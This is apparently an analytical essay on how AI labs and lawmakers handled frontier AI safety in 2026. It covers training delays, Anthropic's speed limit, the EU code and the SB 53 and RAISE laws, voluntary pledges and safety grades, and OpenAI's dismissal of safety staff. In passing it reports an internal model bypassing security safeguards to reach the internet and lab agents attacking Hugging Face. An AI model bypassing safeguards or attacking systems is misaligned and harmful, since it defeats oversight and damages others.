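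International coordination made less progress. Trump rejected calls for cooperation with China, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But the White House had arranged a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help after an accident, but it gives neither country a reason to expect the other to slow down.

### Did any lab slow down?

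Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI postponed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. This was a real delay, but a company that cared only about lawsuits and its reputation might have done the same. On the day of the accord, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more capable and independent in everyday life.

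Anthropic's six-week delay, which Amodei called proactive, is better evidence. It pushed the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training, back from November to January at the earliest. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Some of the time gained evidently went into making AI safer, as Amodei had said in September it must.

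In the same announcement, Amodei turned the idea of pacing into five principles for a US law. He wants risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules to pace the frontier as a whole. He argues that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed and should not weaken companies' liability for harm.

The speed limit is the most concrete addition. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and said the period might get longer. He had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times attributed the difference to pressure from investors and competition.

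In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver has to stop. He first took Amodei to be suggesting a slowdown to about 50 km/h, but after reading the second essay he changed this to 85.

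A rough calculation supports the complaint about the 14-day wait, though not the demand to stop. Häggström assumes that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

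The six-week delay also looks short given the speed of research. The Straits Times reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If a lab working at twice its old speed stopped for six weeks, then six weeks after resuming it would have done as much as in twelve weeks at its old speed. Anthropic delayed one stage of training rather than stopping all its research, so it would catch up sooner.

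Whether any lab slowed down depends on what its pace is compared with. Anthropic put off its next training run until at least January, and OpenAI postponed training its most powerful models. Neither delay shows that AI is advancing more slowly than it was a year earlier. Outsiders also have to rely on the companies for the original schedule, so a lab could postpone a run that was already late and say it did so out of caution.

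### The lawsuit against agreeing to slow down

Labs that want to slow down together also face a legal problem. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the lab leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

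Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to offer customers less, and a coordinated delay could look like such an agreement to subscribers. Amodei had already written in September that some useful forms of coordination were legally challenging and would need government support, and he had asked for a narrow exemption for safety talks. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law before working on safety.

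Both can be right, because they are talking about different measures. A lab can hire evaluators or postpone its own training without asking anyone, but it needs its rivals' cooperation for a promise such as "we will wait if you wait". That promise would do most to change a lab's estimate of whether its rival will wait. The suit makes discussing it riskier, whatever the court decides. It may also push labs to announce delays one at a time and hope that others follow, as Anthropic did in November.

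The obstacle doesn't explain the size of the measures that labs took alone. Anthropic didn't need a competitor's agreement to choose 60 days instead of 14, and OpenAI didn't need it to give Apollo the same access as an employee.

### Can a belief that changes within months be an institution?

Events at Anthropic roughly fit the timing test, in which a belief changes first and safety measures follow. The company supported a joint pause in June, promised evaluators in September, admitted them in October and announced its delay in November, and no new federal law required any of these steps. The delay also came after the midterm elections, which counts against Sacks's suspicion of an election-season show. But Anthropic still faced political pressure. Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing, so the company could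 have been preparing for the next Congress.

Comparing companies slightly strengthens the case that beliefs shaped their leaders' positions. All the companies knew about the Hugging Face attack, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident of its own. Zuckerberg still concluded that each lab should look after itself, while the same events led Amodei to call for a joint slowdown. They interpreted the attack so differently that it can't explain their positions by itself. But the leaders' commercial interests also differed, and a slower industry might buy fewer of the chips Huang's company sells.

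OpenAI's promise of evaluators looks most like the copying that DiMaggio and Powell described. Altman made the promise within hours of Amodei's essay, before anyone knew whether the arrangement worked, and the version OpenAI adopted two months later was weaker. The labs with safety frameworks had done much the same, copying the outline and leaving out the demanding parts.

Pacing is too new to be an institution by Geels's standard of years or decades. Leaders also still argue for it in long essays, whereas people seldom explain what they take for granted. It is better described as a revised expectation about how fast AI will improve and what a delay would achieve. Such expectations can change within months and still affect what a company does soon afterward.

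It is unclear how many people inside the labs share their leaders' view that the pace should slow. Lotz describes reporting that some Anthropic employees had come to expect humanity to hand over authority safely to superintelligent systems. Amodei rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. Employees who expect a safe handover may see much less need for a delay than he does.

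Other beliefs hardly changed during these months. In January and again in November, Amodei held that stopping was infeasible and that democracies must stay ahead of China. Altman said that progress would remain rapid, and Zuckerberg and Huang wanted no coordinated slowdown. The leaders disagreed about pace, but none of them proposed stopping. Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, a question missing from most of their exchange. Nadella came closest to raising this when he objected to control by a handful of companies. If the labs have a cognitive rule here, it is more likely the assumption that they will keep building AI and help set the terms than anything they said about speed.

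Embedded evaluation might become an institution, because it already has contracts, office space and access rights that don't depend on the latest forecasts. One sign would be a lab having to explain why it has no embedded evaluators. Another would be OpenAI renewing Apollo's access after the four months, especially if Apollo's reports are unfavourable.

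## How much does regulation explain?

No law required the embedded evaluators or the training delays of autumn 2026. But by then the European Union and California required the largest AI companies to have a safety framework and report serious incidents, and New York had passed a similar law. All three laws came after the leading labs' own frameworks and adopted much of their content, so regulation can't explain why the first labs acted, except where they were anticipating it. It explains more about what labs have to tell governments, and about companies that had promised a framework without writing one.

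### What the law requires at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Providers must document their models and have a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also test and secure them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

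The Act gives little detail on how to do this. The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other routes, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

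California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. New York's law is the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | EU AI Act and its code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | The same |
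| In force | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Framework | Full copy to the EU's AI Office; public summary where necessary | Published | Published |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Going ahead with a model | Only if the company finds the risk acceptable | No separate rule | No separate rule |
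| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The incident deadlines and the rule on going ahead come from the European code, so they bind signatories only indirectly. Models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

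SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the company's own use of its models. It doesn't set the thresholds or specify what result should stop a release. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as taking a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

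The American fines are very small for a frontier lab. Anthropic was earning $65 billion a year in August 2026, so a $1 million fine would equal about eight minutes of its revenue. A European fine for a company of that size could approach $2 billion. In the two-lab calculation above, only the European fine looks large enough to change a decision, and only if managers expect the AI Office to impose it. Enforcement began four months ago, so they have little experience to go on.

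The United States still has no comparable federal law. The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and in late November Amodei was still proposing principles for a federal statute. President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI in December 2025, days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, as the National Law Review reports. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a conflict between New York's law and the administration's wish for a single national standard. New York and California can both accept incident reports made under federal rules that are at least as strict as their own, and California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

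### Who signed the European code?

Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it. Of the twelve companies that METR counted as having safety frameworks, Nvidia, Naver, G42 and the American start-up Magic are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories.

The signatories' reasons were mostly practical. The Decoder reports that OpenAI saw the code as a workable way to meet European rules and expand in the region. Google signed while complaining that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe, delay approvals and force companies to reveal trade secrets. Signing is therefore poor evidence that a company agrees with the code.

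Refusing to sign the code is also poor evidence that a company rejects the safety measures in it. Joel Kaplan of Meta, which refused to sign, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates a revised version of Meta's own framework to 14 July 2025, four days after the code appeared. Kroet (2025) points out in Euronews that companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. Meta therefore has to prove its compliance in some other way.

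xAI objected to the rest of the code as harmful to innovation, and to the copyright rules in particular. It accepted the safety chapter, perhaps because that chapter asks for much of what xAI had already promised in Seoul.

### Did labs or lawmakers come first?

| Practice | Voluntary version | Legal version | Who came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | California, January 2026 | Labs |
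| Reporting incidents to a government | Seoul signatories promise in May 2024 to share information, with no deadline | European code, July 2025; California, January 2026 | Lawmakers, for fixed deadlines |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Anthropic has an anonymous internal channel by May 2025 | California, January 2026 | Labs for the channel, lawmakers for protection outside the company |
| Assessing internal use | METR proposes safeguards for use by a lab's own staff, September 2023 | European code, July 2025; California, January 2026 | METR for the idea, lawmakers for regular reports to a government |

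Labs or their advisers introduced practices that a company can run by itself before lawmakers did. Lawmakers acted first on measures that give someone outside the company information or rights, which also tend to be the measures where a company has most to lose.

Whistleblowing shows the difference between voluntary measures and legal requirements. A company can set up a hotline for staff who think it has broken its own policy and then ignore the calls. SB 53 forbids a developer from punishing certain employees who warn the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger. If an employee shows that the warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

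This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who discovers a danger by accident would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's Act has no whistleblower section. The European code mentions not retaliating against staff only as one example of what a healthy risk culture looks like.

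The rules on incidents also have gaps. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Under that law, a critical safety incident usually involves death, injury or a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage). The July attack did little damage, so SB 53 would cover it only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The European code is broader and calls for a report within five days when a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

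Assessments of internal use are harder to attribute to either regulation or shared expectations. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a confidential summary of these assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. In New York, the regulator will have to agree to the schedule. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports, which also cover some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund find the reports' content broadly consistent with what California and the European code expect companies to submit. The law may have prompted the reports, or Anthropic may have designed one process to serve several purposes. But Anthropic didn't have to publish them, and Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company that explained its decisions in this way.

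### What changed only when the law required it?

Mistral's case shows what a law can add to a promise. By December 2025, the company still hadn't published the framework it promised in Seoul. But it has signed the European code, so if it offers a model with systemic risk, it must write a framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The public might never see the full version, because the code requires a published summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

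For companies that already had a framework, the law mainly added deadlines, official recipients and penalties. The legislatures of both American states justified these additions in nearly identical words, finding that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

SB 53 should remove some differences between companies. The large developers it covers must now publish a framework that includes internal use. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

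Differences in substance have lasted longer. In July 2026, half a year after SB 53 took effect, the Future of Life Institute still found that some frameworks had no numerical thresholds or genuinely independent audits. A company can comply with the law despite these weaknesses. SB 53 requires each developer to describe how it "approaches" the use of outside assessors, so a company that rarely uses them can comply by saying so. New York's law requires a description "in detail" of how the company "handles" the same subject, which may let its regulator demand more.

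### Anthropic's two frameworks

Both American laws allow the state to fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. This makes the company's voluntary promises legally binding, but the company still decides what to promise and can change or withdraw its promises later. SB 53 only requires it to publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause, and the law did not prohibit this.

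Such a rule also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a lab risks a fine for skipping an outside audit only if it has promised one.

Shortly before the February rewrite, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Each document's requirements go beyond the other's in some respects.

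| Subject | What the law or the European code asks | Version 3.0 of Anthropic's voluntary policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | SB 53 covers them | Drops them |
| Cyberattacks by AI acting alone | SB 53 covers them | Drops its references to cyber operations |
| Unacceptable risk | The code allows a company to proceed only once it finds the risk acceptable | Anthropic can proceed if it explains why the benefits justify the risk |
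| Reports on internal use | A confidential summary for California, normally every three months | A public Risk Report every three to six months, with redactions |
| Future safety goals | SB 53 asks for none | A public roadmap with goals that Anthropic grades itself on |

The law explains why Anthropic has to deal with dangers that its voluntary policy no longer lists. But Anthropic also kept revising that policy and published a roadmap, neither of which the law required.

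The third row of the table is perhaps the most surprising. Anthropic gave up its general promise to stop when a risk was unacceptable, but it has promised something similar as a signatory of the European code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code lets companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They have to define this in advance, so they can't easily relax the standard just before a release. The European promise therefore constrains companies, though less than a ban would.

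Keeping its voluntary policy separate from its compliance document may not protect Anthropic completely. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the voluntary policy seems to fit that description too. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages such risks, whether in the compliance document or elsewhere, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith.

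### How the labs' ideas entered the law

The frameworks showed lawmakers what was feasible, as the cleaner car did in Geels's example. Williams and Freund write that the frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU.

Lawmakers adopted the labs' definition of the problem as well as the document. Under SB 53, catastrophic risk has only three sources: help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by AI acting without meaningful human supervision, and models that escape control. The leading labs had already chosen to test for much the same dangers. The law's definition leaves out discrimination and unemployment. The European code puts the if-then structure of 2023 into legal language by requiring companies to define measurable risk tiers by what a model can do.

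The code also defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. So the companies' shared opinion becomes part of the standard for judging them, although the code sometimes calls for the "state of the art", which must go beyond best practice.

Two exemptions resemble the labs' arguments about marginal risk. SB 53 excludes dangerous information that is already publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model. The European code exempts a model from its security rules if anyone can download a more capable one. In both cases, a company's obligations depend partly on what others have already released.

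The code even requires companies to write down their expectations. For each risk with tiers, a signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached, and justify the estimate. It may use forecasts made with other companies. A signatory that has never stated when it expects a dangerous capability now has to discuss the question internally, and its answer could affect which safeguards it starts building.

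As a result of this borrowing, the law began to require thresholds just as Anthropic was finding them hard to apply. A company that lost all confidence in thresholds would still have to describe them in its framework. A statute can therefore keep companies acting on a belief after the people who first held it have begun to doubt it.

Some of the resemblance may come from experts who advised or studied both sides. One of the code's vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung, works at GovAI, the institute where Williams and Freund study company frameworks.

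Commercial interest also shaped the laws. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. New York's original bill would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025), but the final Act has no such ban. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which clashed with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

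Schneiberg and Clemens distinguish between options that people reject and options they cannot imagine. New York's legislators voted for a ban on dangerous releases, so its later removal reflects political pressure and perhaps drafting, not a shared belief that made a ban unthinkable. By contrast, both the stricter bills and the laws that replaced them concentrated on mass casualties and enormous financial damage, and the dispute was mainly about what companies had to do to prevent them. If the labs' ideas limited what lawmakers considered, they probably did so by influencing which dangers the bills addressed.

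### Do governments mean the same thing by AI?

Guo and Zhang (2026) argue in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that European, American and Chinese officials all talk about AI safety but are governing different things. Guo and Zhang collected official policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and mapped which terms appeared within 15 words of each other.

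To find the terms most closely tied to "safety", they used a score called normalised pointwise mutual information. If p(x) is the share of passages that contain term x, and p(x,y) the share that contain both x and y, the score is:

ln[p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −ln p(x,y)

The score is 0 if the terms appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always appear together. For example, if each term appears in 10% of passages and both appear in 5%, the score is ln 5 / ln 20, or about 0.54.

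| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | High risk | Risk | *Anquan*, which means both safety and security |
| Terms closest to "safety" | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Stability (0.24), testing (0.23) |
| Term most tied to other central terms | Conformity assessment | Education | Generated content |
| What AI is, in Guo and Zhang's reading | A product to certify | A system to optimise | Part of the infrastructure of society |

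Guo and Zhang conclude that international agreements fail partly because the parties aren't thinking of the same thing, even when they share values. An official who thinks of safety as social stability and one who thinks of it as technical reliability could sign the same declaration and then regulate different things.

This conclusion is stronger than the data justify. Each term's share of possible links is a multiple of 1/49, so each network probably contained 50 terms. If so, "high risk" leads the European network with 18 links, only two more than "AI system". "Right" has 18 links in the American texts and 15 in the European ones, which doesn't fit well with a contrast between a European focus on rights and an American focus on markets. Part of the American material also describes a policy that no longer exists, because Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

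The contrast also seems to weaken for frontier models. Much of the European vocabulary, such as conformity assessment, comes from the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems like hiring software. The European code and SB 53 are more alike. Under both, companies write frameworks, set capability thresholds and report incidents, probably because both drew on documents the labs had already written. Governments that oversee the same few companies and start from those companies' own policies may end up regulating the same thing.

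China may be an exception. Its rules focus on what models generate and how providers label it, so a lab there has more reason to build content filters than to publish a threshold for bioweapons risk. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison lists safety frameworks for five American and British labs but none for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had promised one in Seoul.

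## How much do stated safety norms explain?

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models for serious dangers, guard the weights against theft and tell the public what the models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. No law backed the promises and nobody was assigned to check them, so they are a good test of how well companies keep voluntary promises. By the end of 2024, outsiders could confirm that the companies had done about half of what they promised. Companies generally did better on the less demanding promises, and they were slow to keep promises to invite outsiders to look for faults.

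### Checking the White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no items, each taken word for word from the original text. They looked for proof in documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and item and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

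The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that works on safety. They averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. It is unclear how much of this gap membership explains, the same puzzle that Schneiberg and Clemens discuss for a personnel association. The Forum publishes technical reports that help companies keep such promises, and its members may also shame one another into behaving better. But companies that build frontier models have more reason to reassure the government, whether or not they belong to an association.

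A company could score low without having broken a promise. The companies had agreed to publish evidence for only one of the eight commitments, so a zero on any of the others may mean that a company did the work but didn't publish evidence of it. High scores can mislead too. Eight companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and audio, worth 4 of the 30 points, because they made no image or audio models. Every company also reported what its model could do, but it would probably have done so without the commitment because such reports help advertise the model.

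### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' safety practices as well as their promises. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators that the institute had collected by 3 June 2026. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for three of the areas. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI that could threaten humanity.

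| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D | No |
| xAI | F | D | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- | No |
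| Mistral | F | F | F | D- | No |

All nine companies did better at sharing information than at existential safety, perhaps because publishing a document is much easier than controlling a very capable model.

The four companies that didn't answer the institute's survey also received the four lowest grades. They may have had little to report, or not answering may have lowered their grades. The grades are also judgements, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. Of the eight companies that the institute had also graded in its previous edition, four received lower grades this time and only Meta received a higher one. The companies may have been behaving worse, or the experts may have expected more of them as their models became more capable.

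The institute's clearest finding about promises is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. All four also gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

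### Do labs act on what outside testers find?

Most people would agree that a company should act when it learns of a danger in its model. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, checks how often companies visibly do so. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings. Of these, 211 were about a problem with an identifiable model or developer, of a kind that the labs' own frameworks treat as a possible hazard.

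The researchers classed 179 findings as significant risks. For 154 of those (86%), they found no public document in which the company described a specific and proportionate fix and linked it to the finding. Governments did little more, taking up 40 of the 211 findings and taking binding action in only one case.

This method misses problems that companies fixed quietly. If companies publicly credited outsiders for only one fix in four, the true response rate to significant findings would be about 56%, not 14%. The researchers also couldn't count findings that never became public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes exit clauses that let a developer keep bad news private, so readers learn only that a review took place. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to check developers' claims about safety and security.

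The 86% suggests that labs feel little obligation to answer their testers in public, though it doesn't measure how many dangers the labs ignored.

### Cost, visibility or belief?

The table compares seven promises. The first six come from the White House commitments and are shown with Wang and colleagues' scores. The seventh comes from the labs' own frameworks. The ratings of cost, visibility and fit are rough judgements.

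| Promise | Record | Cost | Visible to outsiders | Fits the labs' stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | All 16 companies | Low | Yes | Neutral |
| Label AI-made images and audio | 84% on average, among companies that make them | Low to moderate | Yes | Neutral |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | 34% on average | Low | Yes | Yes |
| Protect model weights | 17% on average | High | Hardly | Yes, for labs that fear theft |
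| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 companies | Moderate | Partly | Yes, for labs that want government involved |
| Help citizens understand AI | No company | Low | Yes | Neutral |
| Pause alone if safeguards fall behind | Four labs weakened or withdrew it | Very high | Yes | No |

(For model weights, Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9%, but only 17% fits their scores for individual companies.)

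These scores can't fairly test the effect of visibility, because Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence, so a promise that companies kept in secret was bound to score badly. But visibility clearly isn't enough to make companies keep a promise. Half of them scored zero on the commitment to reward people for finding flaws, even though such a reward only works if people hear about it.

Cost explains why every company kept a promise that doubled as marketing, and why leading labs backed away from one that could have stopped their business for years. It doesn't explain why so few companies rewarded outsiders for finding flaws, since they could easily afford to. They may dislike inviting strangers to look for faults. Several measures that give outsiders information or rights also came only after lawmakers acted.

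Companies' expectations about AI are more useful than their stated commitments for telling them apart. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, which both expect powerful AI soon, could show that they had tested for all the dangers named in the commitments, and only they had agreed to give the US government's AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. However, they also had some of the most advanced models, which the government had most reason to examine. Meta scored zero on protecting model weights at a time when it was giving away the weights of its main models, so the promise to protect them had little to do with how it worked.

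Of the three, cost seems the best guide to which promises fail, and belief may help predict which companies keep the rest.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is an exception. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its model because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. A company that kept only the promises that were easy to keep would have given in. But the limits Anthropic defended were narrow. When journalists later asked Amodei about the model's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used it, but maintained that the use didn't violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

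### How employees put pressure on a lab

Somebody has to notice when a company breaks a norm and make the company uncomfortable about it. Employees can do both, since they see what happens inside the company and it needs their skills.

In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Many staff therefore supported the idea two months before four lab leaders endorsed it, though the number of signatures doesn't show what share of employees agreed. The letter may have influenced the leaders, but the attack could also have alarmed both groups independently. Anthropic had already supported a conditional joint pause in June.

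Resignations seem to work mainly by reaching people outside the company. The Anthropic researcher who resigned in September got the attention of legislators, who can threaten a lab with new laws. Earlier departures from OpenAI had less obvious results. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the company, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left later, complained that his team was becoming a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Windows Central reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, dismissed this complaint. If Kokotajlo and Cunningham were right, the earlier departures hadn't changed the company's habits. Resignations also remove people who might have objected later.

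Some departures are hard for outsiders to interpret. In February 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive who had opposed plans for erotic content in ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague and that she called the accusation "absolutely false".

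Whistleblowing policies are meant to let people object without leaving. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) urged Anthropic to publish a full policy "to match OpenAI's", a mild form of shaming by comparison. The institute openly says it wants to create reputational pressure. But a good written policy may not be enough. The 2026 edition rates Meta's policy as reasonable, but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

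There is very little evidence that hiring enforces safety norms. Amodei's claim that recruits influence rival labs is plausible because good researchers are scarce, but he runs the company that benefits from people believing it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, had coined the term "pacing", according to a letter the three published on 8 October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and NPR report the reasons each of the three remembers hearing.

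| Employee | Reason the company gave, as the employee recalls it | The employee's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, and IT didn't remove it when she asked |

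OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each of them had violated policies more than once. According to an internal memo, OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, which included continuing to work with outside evaluators and ensuring that models can still be monitored.

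Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the specific violations and the three have an interest in defending their conduct. OpenAI didn't link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Fortune. But it told NPR that the mishandling of information "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, in NPR's words, which suggests that this work was part of the complaint.

In the dispute, the rule that safety researchers should be frank with evaluators conflicted with the rule that employees must protect confidential information. The company can enforce confidentiality by dismissing people, while employees who value frankness can only complain or leave. California's whistleblower protection would probably not help them much, because talking to a private evaluator is different from warning the authorities.

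Even if every dismissal was justified, the secrecy about the reasons could make other employees more cautious. Someone who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure which conversations with METR are safe.

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November.

### Can a lab make too many promises?

By late 2026 a leading lab might have made safety promises to the White House, in Seoul, in its own framework and in the White House Accord. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, Floridi, a philosopher at Yale and Bologna, argues that such promises can devalue one another, much as money loses value when a central bank issues too much of it. He is mainly concerned with government declarations but thinks companies' safety policies have the same weakness.

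In Floridi's version of Aesop's fable about the boy who cried wolf, the wolf is real every time. People stop responding because they notice that nobody does anything after the alarm, not because the boy lied. Companies, meanwhile, learn that signing requires nothing of them while refusing looks bad, so they sign and change very little. The public sees the activity and assumes somebody is in charge, which weakens the demand for laws.

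Floridi doesn't object to every voluntary promise. He distinguishes "iterative" ones, which lead towards binding rules, from "substitutive" ones, which take their place. Four features help to identify the iterative kind:

- a review or an expiry date;
- a timetable for a binding rule;
- specific duties for named parties;
- some form of monitoring or reporting.

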